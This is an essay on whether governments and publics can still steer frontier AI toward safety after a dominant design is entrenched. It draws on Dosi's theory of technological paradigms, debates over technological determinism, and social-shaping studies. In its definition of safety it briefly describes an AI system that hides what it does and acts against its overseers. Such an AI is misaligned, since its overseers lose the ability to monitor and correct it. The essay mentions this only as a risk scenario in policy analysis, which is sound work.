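# Whether society can still redirect frontier AI once a dominant design is entrenched

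## The question, and the argument that it is too late

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the methods by which developers build them. Scholars of innovation have a standard account of how a technology matures. Rival designs compete for some years, then nearly all producers adopt one set of core design choices, the dominant design, and from then on engineers mostly improve it. Several theories in this tradition, the economist Giovanni Dosi's among them, hold that governments and publics have most influence while the rivalry lasts. If frontier AI has already passed that point, social choice may come too late to turn it toward safety. (Social choice here means deliberate collective decision by governments, publics, professions or firms acting together.)

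Railway gauges show why timing might matter. Early British companies laid track of different widths, and Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that more than twenty incompatible gauges in the United States gave way to a single standard after the Union won the Civil War. In both countries, a political event settled the standard while several gauges were still in use. A legislature that preferred another width fifty years later would have had to re-lay the country's track.

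Policymakers who act early have little evidence to guide them and may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If the standard account of dominant designs is right, the design may also be entrenched by the time the evidence arrives.

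### How developers build a frontier system

A frontier system begins as a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Nobody writes out the network's rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error until the outputs improve. Most leading models use a type of network called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

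Developers first pretrain the network on billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. At this stage, a language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little skill at following instructions.

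Post-training supplies that skill and, increasingly, much else. In reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. The reward may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check when the task has a verifiable answer, as in arithmetic or coding. This training also teaches models to work through a problem in explicit steps before answering. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The result is an agent, a system that takes a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little supervision. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey of eight years of language models, reports that by mid-2026 developers judged their flagship models mainly on long agentic tasks and no longer on question answering.

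*K2-Horizon* (2026) openly documents one such process for a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them to process each fragment of text. The developers used about ten trillion fragments of synthetic text in pretraining and introduced records of agents at work before post-training began. They then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in search, tool use, scientific reasoning and other fields, and merged them into one model.

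The leading firms disclose much less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes its training data in general terms (public web pages, other public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models) and describes post-training as shaping an assistant whose behaviour fits a written constitution. Outsiders therefore know the outline of how frontier models are built better than the details, and anyone who claims that all the leading developers use the same design is partly guessing.

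Few organisations can afford to compete. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Indian daily Amar Ujala, counts 44 major proprietary models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, twelve of them in the final six weeks. The lead changes often. In November, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, in the trade outlet PYMNTS, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is level with the proprietary leaders or close behind them. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, by the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), puts commitments to pay for computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic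 and $750 billion for OpenAI. These figures are unofficial, but they give an idea of how much money now depends on the present way of building AI.

### What society might change

Talk of "controlling AI" often fails to distinguish between the speed of development, its direction, and the use of finished systems. On speed, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene, wants an international "off switch" that would let governments halt development. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines that proposal alongside competing ones.

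Direction is which kinds of system get developed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, raise a question of direction when they ask whether to build agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help the people who do them. (They think the choice is an illusion.)

Use is what people do with systems that already exist. The European Union's AI Act largely regulates use, attaching stricter duties to "high-risk" applications. Use can vary even when the technology stays the same. Anthropic's two September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, but Fable blocks requests in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

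The speed, use and direction of AI development affect one another. Banning a use removes its revenue, which may change what developers build next, and a long halt might give an alternative design time to mature. But a society could slow AI and restrict its use without changing the kind of system being developed. The theories of dominant designs are mainly about direction.

Safety here means a low risk of severe harm from the misuse of AI systems, or from systems that act against their overseers' intentions. Anthropic's system card describes a concrete version of each. The first is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. The second is a system that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and some ability to hide what it does, whose actions make a later catastrophe much more likely. In assessing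 its own product, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as capable of giving the weapons help, as a precaution, and accepts that the second scenario applies to the model too. It also holds that its safeguards keep the weapons risk low, and that the model's stronger covert abilities have not raised the other risk above its August estimate.

This definition leaves out job losses, bias and emotional dependence on chatbots, which many critics of AI would put first. It is narrow because catastrophic harms fall mostly on people who neither built nor bought the system. Sales alone give a developer little reason to prevent them, so these are the harms whose prevention would depend most on social choice.

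### Technological determinism

The suspicion that nobody steers technology is much older than AI. Strong technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. The weak form, as Jedlička defines it, allows that society pushes back but holds that technical momentum is stronger. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Marx's remark concerns the effect of machines on society, but the part of the doctrine that matters for steering is its account of how technology develops. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) finds deterministic thinking dominant in computing, where people presuppose that "AI" will shape the future.

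Barnett and colleagues, who write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make the determinist case. They point out that inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same process for smelting aluminium. Civilisations that had no contact with each other also developed writing, metallurgy and irrigation. Barnett and colleagues then address counterexamples. They say the United States could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job nearly as cheaply, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread. They also argue that abstaining from human cloning for a generation proves little, since cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. They conclude that societies may delay a technology with large and quick rewards, or regulate its use,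 but cannot forgo it.

This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. By their own account, writing emerged on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China, so the societies converged on its function but not its form. Safety may depend on the form, because two AI systems could do the same work equally well and differ greatly in how easily an overseer can inspect or stop them.

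Critics have gone further. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, calls the Mechanize view closer to faith than to law and offers renewable energy as a model of technology that people steered deliberately. *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technical paths, but concedes that their relevance to modern technology is open to dispute. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI-risk researcher Jan Kulveit objects that complete determinism leaves no room for humanity to get better at acting together. That is a fair point about the long run, but it gives no reason to expect the improvement to come in time. Sociologists of technology reply instead that social groups shape an artefact through the meanings they give it, an argument that *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (2025) applies to chatbots. In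 the classic version of this view, the shaping continues at least until closure, when the groups stop disputing what the artefact is for and which form of it works.

Writers on AI risk often treat advanced AI as inevitable but its safety as open to choice. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the belief in inevitability to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who declared in 1983 that a technological singularity was certain to come. Ten years later he argued that competition would drive it, because people would stop at nothing to gain the advantage of building superhuman machines first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the weaker claim that this outcome is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Oldenburg and Papyshev nonetheless count him among those who present human-level AI as an unavoidable milestone while calling for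 experts to govern it. They also find determinism among AI enthusiasts and among critics of present harms, but they rely on one manifesto for each camp. They also use the word "determinism" loosely, since anyone who predicts disaster unless people act assumes that people can act.

The mixed position, that advanced AI is inevitable but its safety can still be influenced, is consistent because competition might guarantee that somebody builds the technology and still leave several ways of building it. But anyone who holds this position should explain why the pressures that make the technology inevitable would not also affect its safety.

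### The argument in four premises

According to the pessimistic argument, those pressures do extend to safety, at least by now. The argument is less sweeping than determinism because it allows that a different choice earlier could have led to a different outcome.

1. Frontier AI has a dominant design.
2. Increasing returns keep development on that design's trajectory.
3. Economic criteria decide which further developments firms pursue, and they reward safety only where developers or buyers gain from it.
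4. Once the design is entrenched, social choice can neither change those criteria nor replace the design at a cost anyone will bear.

Therefore social choice cannot redirect frontier AI toward safety.

A technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes the next more attractive, for instance because more engineers know it and more suppliers cater to it. Increasing returns can lead to lock-in, where switching to another design costs more than any single actor gains from it, even if everyone would be better off after the switch. A technology's trajectory is the path along which engineers improve it. Economic criteria are the tests of cost, performance and profit that firms, buyers and investors use to choose among possible developments.

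The conclusion follows from considering the two ways society could redirect frontier AI. It could replace the design by moving development to a different core, or it could keep the core and steer how developers build or improve it. Premises 1 and 2 together establish that the design is entrenched, and premise 4 then rules out replacing it. As for steering, by premise 3 developers choose improvements by economic criteria, so society could get safety work that benefits neither developer nor buyer only by changing those criteria, which premise 4 also rules out.

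The reasoning depends on a broad reading of "economic criteria". Suppose a law forbids the sale of any model that fails a safety test. On a narrow reading, investors and buyers still apply the same tests of cost and profit to the models that remain legal. Society has then redirected the technology without changing the criteria, which leaves a gap in the argument. The broad reading closes this gap because the law does change the criteria by making unsafe models unprofitable. But premise 4 must then make the very strong claim that no law, subsidy, liability rule or purchasing standard that people would accept could change what is profitable.

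Even if every premise is true, frontier AI won't necessarily be dangerous. Developers will supply as much safety as their customers pay for, and society could still slow development or restrict use. The argument excludes only a deliberate change of direction beyond what the market would have produced.

Denying premise 1 means claiming that rival designs are still competing at the frontier, and whether they are largely depends on how finely one counts designs. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that replaces standard attention with a more efficient mechanism in three of every four attention layers. On very long inputs, the model needs about a quarter of the memory and computation that it would need with standard attention throughout. An engineer might call this a new architecture, but a regulator worried about large pretrained networks that act as agents would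 see no relevant change. The absence of a dominant design would also not be good news in itself, since the eventual winner might be no safer.

Someone who rejects premise 2 has to show that the skills, chips, data and money now devoted to the present design could move to another without great loss. Some assets, such as trained weights, can transfer poorly. When the developers of Solar Open 2 changed the architecture, they could reuse its predecessor's weights for only about 2.3% of the new model's parameters. Engineers and data centres may well transfer more easily.

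One reply to premise 3 is that developers sometimes accept losses for the sake of safety with no prospect of gain. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with certain biological research even though it judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons, and it presumably lost some customers as a result. A sceptic will answer that a good reputation is also a gain. Another reply accepts the premise but holds that it is harmless, because a company that runs agents in its own systems has every reason to buy agents that stay within bounds. Against both replies, the *International AI Safety Report* warns that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk.

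The argument depends most on premise 4. A single historical case in which policy changed an entrenched design with tolerable losses would refute the premise as a general claim. A defender could then argue that AI is special, and Barnett and colleagues supply a reason, since a country that gave up frontier AI might find no substitute for it. But their test concerns forgoing a technology altogether. Steering within the design requires much less, because society keeps the technology and developers give up some capability, money or time to make it safer. If they give up only a little, the comparison with nuclear weapons loses most of its force.

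How much anyone will give up to redirect AI depends partly on what they expect others to do. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to develop it first. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its depositors expect it to, whatever the state of its accounts. A government that thinks redirection is hopeless has no reason to contribute, and if enough governments and firms think so, premise 4 will be true partly because they believed it.

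## Technological paradigms and trajectories

The pessimistic argument takes its picture of technical change from economics, mainly from Dosi (1982), *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, which sought to explain why most technical change is gradual and some of it abrupt. Dosi found both of the existing explanations inadequate. On the "demand-pull" view, firms choose techniques to satisfy the wants that buyers express, which presupposes that the techniques already exist. On the "technology-push" view, scientists supply industry with new possibilities, and prices and profits hardly matter. Dosi thought that the market alone could not account for radically new technologies, which came out of an interplay of scientific advances, economic conditions, institutions and unsolved problems on the old technological path.

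### Engineering as a kind of normal science

Dosi borrowed his main idea from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they take a celebrated achievement as their model, or paradigm, and use similar methods to solve the puzzles it leaves open. They exchange one paradigm for another only in rare revolutions. Imre Lakatos described research programmes, whose members protect a hard core of assumptions and adjust everything around it. Dosi suggested that engineers work in much the same way.

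Giovanni Dosi defines a technological paradigm as a model for solving selected technical problems, using selected scientific principles and selected materials. Engineers could have chosen other problems, principles or materials. A technological trajectory is the ordinary course of problem solving within a paradigm, in which engineers improve the trade-offs that the paradigm defines.

An aircraft designer, for example, works with wing loading (the weight per unit of wing area), take-off weight, speed, range and cost, and gaining range usually means giving up something else. If every new aircraft is plotted as a point in a space with these quantities as its axes, progress appears as a movement of the best designs, such as towards more range for the same weight and speed. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, point out that anyone can in principle measure such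 a path, and they cite studies that found similar regularities in semiconductors, farm equipment and cars. Dosi originally pictured a trajectory as a cylinder in this space. The paradigm sets the walls, but engineers can still move in several directions inside them.

Each paradigm has its own idea of progress. Engineers who share a paradigm don't need to argue about what "better" means, but engineers in another may measure different things, so it is hard to say in advance which paradigm is superior. In frontier AI, a higher score on long coding tasks counts as progress without further discussion, but making the system's reasoning easier for an overseer to follow counts only if developers measure it.

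Dosi held that a shared model also makes engineers and their employers concentrate so hard on the familiar line of improvement that they become, in effect, blind to other possibilities. They may well have heard of the alternatives, but their training, equipment, suppliers and promotion prospects are all tied to the established approach, so an alternative has to look very good before anyone spends a year on it. Dosi and colleagues add that a paradigm also guides engineers, who would otherwise have little idea which experiments were likely to work.

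Dosi also argued that established paths have momentum, and the later work explains this by how engineers and firms learn. Learning is local, meaning that engineers mostly explore techniques close to those already in use. It is also cumulative, since today's solutions build on yesterday's. Much of what engineers know is tacit as well. A manual on making microprocessors is only information, as Dosi and colleagues put it, and a firm needs prior skill to follow the instructions. Such skill takes years to build, and a firm that has it in one technology can't simply buy the equivalent in another.

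The idea of momentum came partly from Nelson and Winter's *In search of useful theory of innovation* (1977), which described "natural trajectories" of technical progress. Their best-known example is the DC-3 airliner of the 1930s, which established a pattern of metal-skinned, low-winged aircraft with piston engines. For about two decades, designers mostly made planes of this pattern larger and more efficient. Nelson and Winter thought that some trajectories, such as mechanising manual work and exploiting economies of scale, ran through many industries at once. "Natural" is an unfortunate word, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie later objected to it. The DC-3 shows that engineers agreed about where the next improvements lay, but they may have agreed for social reasons.

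### Selection before and after a paradigm wins

In Dosi's account, society plays a different role before a paradigm is established than it does afterward. Beforehand, scientific knowledge and innovators' need for some prospect of profit limit the candidate paradigms but leave a good deal undecided. States, incumbent firms, inventors and other groups then decide which candidates to explore and which qualities research should aim for. Dosi and colleagues call this *ex ante* selection. They doubt that anyone will find a general theory of it, because the deciding factors differ so much from case to case. One of their examples is numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions. The historian David Noble argued that concerns about power over the workforce influenced the choice of this approach.

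Afterwards, selection happens mainly in markets, once products exist (*ex post*). Buyers choose among products, which raises or lowers firms' profits, and investors choose among firms directly. When a firm grows or fails, its techniques and working routines spread or disappear with it, even though no buyer compared those techniques. Standards, professional bodies and university departments then grow up around the winning technology, and the next generation is trained in it.

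The theory of technological paradigms is the source of the claim that social choice comes early and economic criteria come later, but it draws the line less sharply than that. *Ex ante* selection never stops, because firms and technical associations keep deciding which projects to pursue before any customer sees a result. Economic expectations also affect the early choices. Dosi and colleagues say that social and political forces are crucial both in selecting among would-be paradigms and in shaping the trajectories that engineers explore within each one. They call even this distinction "somewhat artificial". The theory therefore provides no way to calculate a date after which politics no longer matters.

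### How economic conditions affect normal progress

Once a paradigm is established, economic conditions still influence how fast and in which direction engineers advance, but only within its limits. Dosi and colleagues describe four channels for this influence.

Engineers' search heuristics, the rules of thumb they use to decide what to try next, respond to prices and shortages. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called these pressures focusing devices. During the Napoleonic wars, for instance, the continental blockade cut France off from cane sugar and gave the French a reason to work on extracting sugar from beet. A technical bottleneck can have the same effect without any change in price, because when one part of a machine becomes faster, the slowest adjoining part becomes the obvious one to fix.

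Demand affects how firms divide their effort among products. In the 1960s the economist Jacob Schmookler proposed that rates of patenting differ across products because demand for some grows faster than for others. Critics asked whether he meant the demand firms observe or the demand they expect, and if the latter, where the expectations come from. A review by Christopher Freeman found that most innovations described as demand-led were minor steps along existing trajectories, while demand did not lead the early development of synthetic materials, drugs, dyes and robotics. This roughly fits Dosi's view that demand explains ordinary improvements better than the emergence of new technologies.

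The third channel is appropriability, the extent to which innovators can keep the gains from what they invent. If rivals could copy an invention immediately and for free, no profit-seeking firm would pay to produce it. A survey by Richard Levin and others found that firms in most industries relied less on patents, the best-known protection, than on being first and having more production experience. Over 90 percent of the industries surveyed had at least one effective way to protect new products, and about three-quarters had one for new processes. Stronger protection does not reliably produce more innovation. For example, lawsuits over the Wright brothers' patent on steering and stabilising aircraft probably held the industry back considerably.

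Selection among firms and products would operate even if nobody changed how they searched. Firms in the same industry, facing roughly the same prices, differ persistently in productivity and in what they know how to do. If the better performers grow and the others shrink, the average technique in use changes without any firm learning anything.

### Miniaturisation in semiconductors

Dosi's main case was microelectronics, which he examined at book length in *Technical Change and Industrial Transformation* (1984). Microelectronics began unusually close to science. The same research produced both an understanding of the quantum properties of semiconductors and the first transistor, and it won a Nobel Prize in Physics.

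Military buyers influenced the path from the transistor to the integrated circuit. The first transistor, which Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1947, used germanium. Silicon was harder to purify but kept working at higher temperatures, an advantage for armed forces that wanted electronics inside aircraft and missiles. By the late 1950s the American services agreed that circuits had to become smaller and lighter, but disagreed about how. The Army backed stacks of standard-sized ceramic wafers that carried the components. The Air Force sponsored "molecular electronics", a plan to do without separate components. Meanwhile, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, largely with their own money, built whole circuits from a single piece of semiconductor. The first big customers for these integrated circuits were the Air Force, for its Minuteman II missile, and NASA, for the Apollo guidance computer.

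Dosi and colleagues cite the military's role as an example of *ex ante* selection, and I think the details make it more instructive for anyone hoping to steer a technology. The state selected mostly by making clear which problem mattered and paying well for an answer, and the particular solutions it had sponsored lost.

Once the integrated circuit became dominant, progress had an unusually clear direction. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k*, it takes up 1/*k*² of the area, so *k*² times as many fit on the same chip. Engineers at IBM showed in 1974 that if the voltage is also lowered by the same factor, each transistor switches about *k* times faster and uses 1/*k*² of the power, so the heat per unit of area stays the same. With *k* at about 1.4, one round of shrinking doubles the number of transistors on a chip and makes them about 40 percent faster. Normal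 problem solving then meant working out how to achieve the next round, such as how to print finer patterns or wire up more components.

All four economic channels were at work during this period. Computer makers and later consumer electronics firms, which cared more about cost, replaced the military as the main buyers. Heat and power consumption became bottlenecks and drew engineers' attention. The first firm to reach a new size could charge more until its rivals caught up. New factories became so expensive that most manufacturers stopped competing at the smallest sizes, leaving only TSMC, Samsung and Intel by the early 2020s.

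Throughout all this, transistors kept getting smaller. This is good evidence for the theory's central prediction that a trajectory persists under different prices and different customers. It is weaker evidence that a trajectory would persist if customers wanted something else. Shrinking made chips lighter, faster and cheaper per transistor, so a missile designer and a maker of pocket calculators could both want it for different reasons. A safety measure that reduces capability lacks such broad support. But the government never insisted on some other property and made everyone pay for it, so we can't learn from the semiconductor case what would have happened if it had.

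### Two weaknesses in the theory

Dosi called the parallel between technology and science "rather impressionistic", and the two differ in several ways. Scientists mostly judge one another's work, whereas engineers also answer to customers, investors and inspectors who don't share their paradigm. Firms keep much of their knowledge secret, so a community of engineers may share less than a community of physicists. Kuhn's scientists give up a paradigm after its failures accumulate, but a technology can be replaced while it still works well, as vacuum tubes were by transistors.

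The pessimistic argument needs only the claim that engineers search close to what they already know, and that claim rests on studies of industries, not on Kuhn. If anything, the differences between scientific and technological paradigms favour steering, because outsiders, including some who work for governments, have a say in technology that they lack in physics.

A more damaging problem is that trajectories are much easier to recognise afterwards. In 2002, for example, Dosi and colleagues themselves presented Moore's law as the most famous trajectory and described it as a steady exponential rise in both the number of transistors per chip and clock speed (how many cycles a processor completes each second). Within about three years, clock speeds had levelled off because engineers could no longer lower the voltage without transistors leaking too much current. Transistor counts kept rising,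 and designers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. In hindsight, density can be seen as the real trajectory and speed as a by-product, but nobody could have told this from the two curves in 2002.

Klaessig (2021) faced the same difficulty in anticipating AI's trajectory. *Traversing Technology Trajectories* compared the past trajectories of biotechnology and nanotechnology with a prospective one for AI, based on driverless cars. That was a sensible example in August 2021, but general-purpose language models have since become central to the field. People do sometimes predict a trajectory correctly. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and he was broadly right for decades. But chipmakers and their suppliers also used his forecast as a target for their planning, so its success doesn't settle how much of the path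 was due to the technology and how much to the planning.

The concept of a paradigm also risks circularity. If the only evidence for a paradigm is that development followed a regular path, saying that the paradigm caused the path explains nothing. To avoid this, researchers need evidence from before the path emerged of what engineers took for granted, such as design rules, textbooks or research budgets. They also have to decide how large a paradigm is. The transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor could be three paradigms or three steps within one. The vocabulary doesn't help much, since Cimoli and Dosi treat trajectories and dominant designs as largely overlapping, and Dosi and colleagues remark that the names are not so important.

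### What it means for economic criteria to be fixed

People who draw a pessimistic lesson from this theory tend to say that the economic criteria are fixed once a design has won. This could mean fixed for a firm inside the market, by the paradigm, or for society as a whole. Premise 4 of the argument requires the criteria to be fixed for society as a whole.

The theory clearly supports the claim that the market's selection criteria are fixed for a single firm, in the sense that the firm cannot change them by its own decision. Markets select among products after firms have developed them, and a company that ignores what buyers pay for will tend to shrink, whatever its intentions. The largest developers may have some influence over what buyers expect, so the claim is only approximately true of them. Still, it explains why one conscientious firm can't be relied on to redirect an industry.

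A paradigm fixes the criteria if prices don't change which qualities engineers know how to improve, or roughly how far they can trade one for another. Dosi and colleagues endorse this too, as a "first rough approximation". A rise in the price of electricity could make chip designers work harder at saving power, but it could not by itself give them a way to compute without transistors. Similarly, a government could make it very profitable to sell an AI model whose reasoning an overseer can check, and developers might still not know how to build one at the frontier. Money and law can direct research, but existing knowledge limits what researchers find in the next few years.

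Under Dosi's theory, the criteria are not fixed for society as a whole, because governments can change what is profitable through all four channels. Taxes change relative prices, public purchasing is a form of demand, patent law helps determine what innovators can keep, and licensing rules remove some products before buyers choose among them. Dosi has since written with Carolina Castaldi about how societies escape from entrenched technologies, which suggests he thinks they can.

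Although a government could change the criteria, it might not, and the cost might be intolerable. So a pessimist can still defend Premise 4, that nobody will bear the cost. That defence would need evidence about costs and politics, because the theory of paradigms doesn't cover either in the case of AI.

A qualification that Dosi and colleagues make to their own view also lends the pessimist some support. They write that the accumulation of knowledge has an inner logic which social and economic drivers "can hardly overcome at least in the short-term", but they don't say how long the short term is. In semiconductors, a paradigm has lasted for more than sixty years. If frontier AI could do irreversible harm within five or ten years, the pessimist might be right to worry even if society could eventually overcome the constraint.

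## Social shaping of technology, and its limits

In Dosi's theory, social and political forces matter most while paradigms are competing. From the 1980s, a group of sociologists and historians argued that these forces keep shaping a technology for as long as anyone develops it. In their view, people's interests, beliefs and institutions affect which problems engineers take on, what counts as a solution and when a design is finished. If they are right, even a technology that seems to follow its own path depends on people who keep choosing it and could in principle stop.

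### The bicycle

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published the best-known version of this view, the social construction of technology, in 1984. A historian who follows their method starts by listing the relevant social groups, whose members share an interpretation of the artefact. These can include makers, users, journalists, politicians and people who want the artefact banned. The groups often disagree about what the artefact is for, and even about whether it works, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. The historian then works out how the groups stopped disagreeing, a process called closure.

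Pinch and Bijker's main case was the bicycle of the late nineteenth century. The penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, suited well-to-do young men who wanted speed, thrills and an audience, but not women who had to ride in skirts or anyone afraid of falling off. Each group gave engineers a different problem to solve. The lower, chain-driven "safety" bicycle solved the problem of stability and today looks like the better machine, but the penny-farthing's admirers judged bicycles by other standards. Pinch and Bijker therefore think that a historian who explains the safety bicycle's success by its superiority still has to explain whose standards prevailed.

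The air-filled tyre shows how closure can happen. Some riders found it comfortable, while others thought it ugly and a technical nuisance. When bicycles with air tyres began to win races, people who had seen no merit in the tyre as a cushion accepted it as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. In rhetorical closure, the groups simply come to believe that the problem has been solved, often with help from advertising.

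Bijker wrote that machines "'work' because they have been accepted by relevant social groups". The tyre is an awkward example for this view, since persuasion could not have made a slower tyre win races. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, which opens their anthology on the social shaping of technology, reply that Bijker underrates the material world. They agree with him that historians should explain why a machine works instead of taking it for granted.

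Their other complaint is about which groups get counted. Bijker proposed identifying the relevant groups by noting everyone whom historical documents mention in connection with the artefact. A group that had no chance to influence the design may not appear in those documents, and MacKenzie and Wajcman suspect that this often happens to women, ethnic minorities and manual workers. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique that draws on political economy, likewise finds that followers of Pinch and Bijker contributed little on the influence of social structure. This matters for AI safety because a method that starts from the groups with a say in the design would tend to miss most of the people a catastrophe would harm.

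### The wider programme

MacKenzie and Wajcman chose the word "shaping" because "construction" can suggest that something is made up. Their programme covers disputes between rival groups as well as the ordinary circumstances in which engineers work, such as who pays them and what their profession admires.

One of their cases compares two bridge designers. James Finley, who invented the modern suspension bridge in the early nineteenth-century United States, hoped to earn money by licensing his patent to local builders. He let the cables sag by between a sixth and a seventh of the span because this made the calculations easy for craftsmen with little mathematics. In France, the engineer Claude-Louis Navier, who wanted promotion as a mathematical scientist, designed a bridge that would show off deductive reasoning. Some of Finley's bridges fell down, and a mishap during the construction of Navier's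 exposed the project to criticism that ended it. The two men's career goals influenced their designs but could not ensure that the bridges would stand.

MacKenzie and Wajcman also object to how economists use the idea of a paradigm. They read Kuhn's paradigm as an example that people can build on in several ways, whereas talk of a trajectory suggests only one way forward. After the Second World War, American and Soviet engineers both took the German V-2 rocket as their model. The Americans had real V-2s and most of the design team, and the Soviets built replicas with the help of some of the designers. The two countries still developed significantly different missiles, so the shared starting point did not settle the direction, although both ended up with ballistic missiles.

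MacKenzie and Wajcman treat economic criteria the same way. The historian Thomas Hughes showed that Thomas Edison designed his light bulb around the price of gas lighting, which he had to match. Copper wire was a large part of his costs. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which requires less copper, so Edison looked for a filament with high electrical resistance. His economic and technical reasoning are hard to separate. MacKenzie and Wajcman add that prices themselves depend on how a society is organised. Where employers pay women less than men, for instance, a machine that replaces a woman's work has to be cheaper to be worth buying.

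This weakens the idea that economic criteria stand outside society, but it doesn't follow that a government can change them at will. In the Soviet Union, central planners set prices and rewarded managers for the quantity they produced, which made any major retooling a risk. Reforms in 1965 tied the rewards more closely to profit. Since the planners still set prices, managers could earn most by continuing to make old products whose costs had fallen, and innovation slowed. The state had more control over economic criteria than any Western government did, yet its reform had the opposite of the intended effect.

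Williams and Edge reviewed this research in 1996, focusing on Britain and information technology, and saw its variety as its main strength. They compared innovation to a garden of forking paths, where each fork opens routes that may lead to different machines, with different consequences for particular groups. The forks occur both in the design of single artefacts and in the direction of whole research programmes.

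Williams and Edge say that the choices at these forks need not be conscious, which limits how far their account can reassure anyone who wants to steer AI. Finley was only trying to sell licences, which doesn't amount to social choice. Most studies of social shaping show that a technology would have been different in a different society, but few show that a society decided what it wanted and got it. MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves think that new technologies typically emerge from processes that no group controls.

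### Machine tools and control over labour

David Noble's study of machine tools comes closer to showing a deliberate choice. After the Second World War, American engineers could automate metal cutting in at least two ways. In record-playback, the machine recorded the movements as a skilled machinist made the first part, then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer turned a drawing into coded instructions, usually in an office away from the workshop. Industry adopted numerical control. Noble argued that managers preferred it largely because it took knowledge and therefore bargaining power away from the machinists.

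There were also technical reasons to prefer numerical control. The Air Force, which paid for much of its development, wanted aircraft parts with complex curves that were hard to cut by hand.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, admires the study but rejects its general conclusion that capitalists want domination first and treat profit as a means to it. He argues that a firm that put control of its workers ahead of profit would shrink or fail unless something protected it from competition. Military funding arguably protected the American toolmakers for a time. They later lost much of their business to Japanese firms, which were just as capitalist but cared less about controlling their workers.

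MacKenzie suggests that engineers fell back on their existing distrust of labour as a rule of thumb, because nobody could calculate in advance what a new kind of machine tool would cost or earn. In a 1960s survey that Noble quotes, one engineer said he would mechanise even if costs slightly favoured labour.

On this reading, a social preference can decide between designs when their costs are close or unknown, as is common when a technology is new. A preference for a more expensive design needs a sponsor. The American armed forces were willing to sponsor one, so a government can apparently support such a preference for years, although foreign competitors who don't share it may then take the market. Both points would apply to a government that wanted developers to adopt a safer but less capable form of AI.

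### Trajectories as self-fulfilling prophecies

MacKenzie accepts that trajectories have momentum but argues that it isn't inherent to them. In his view, a pattern of technical change continues partly because engineers, managers and investors believe it will and act accordingly. He therefore calls a trajectory an institution, which, like money, lasts as long as enough people have an interest in it and expect others to go along with it.

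MacKenzie's evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example by a factor of ten every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie he had aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. An expert had told the designer that better chips would provide a factor of about four, so he added enough processors to provide the remaining 2.5. The expected rate encouraged designers to be ambitious, but it also limited them, because exceeding the speeds rivals were likely to reach would have added cost and risk for little benefit.

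Such a prophecy can influence even people who dislike what it predicts. Some people feared that accurate nuclear missiles might tempt a country to strike first, but did not oppose them because they assumed no arms treaty could stop accuracy from improving. MacKenzie thinks their silence helped make the improvement possible. He also gives an example of a prophecy that failed, the widespread expectation in the 1960s that airliners would keep getting faster.

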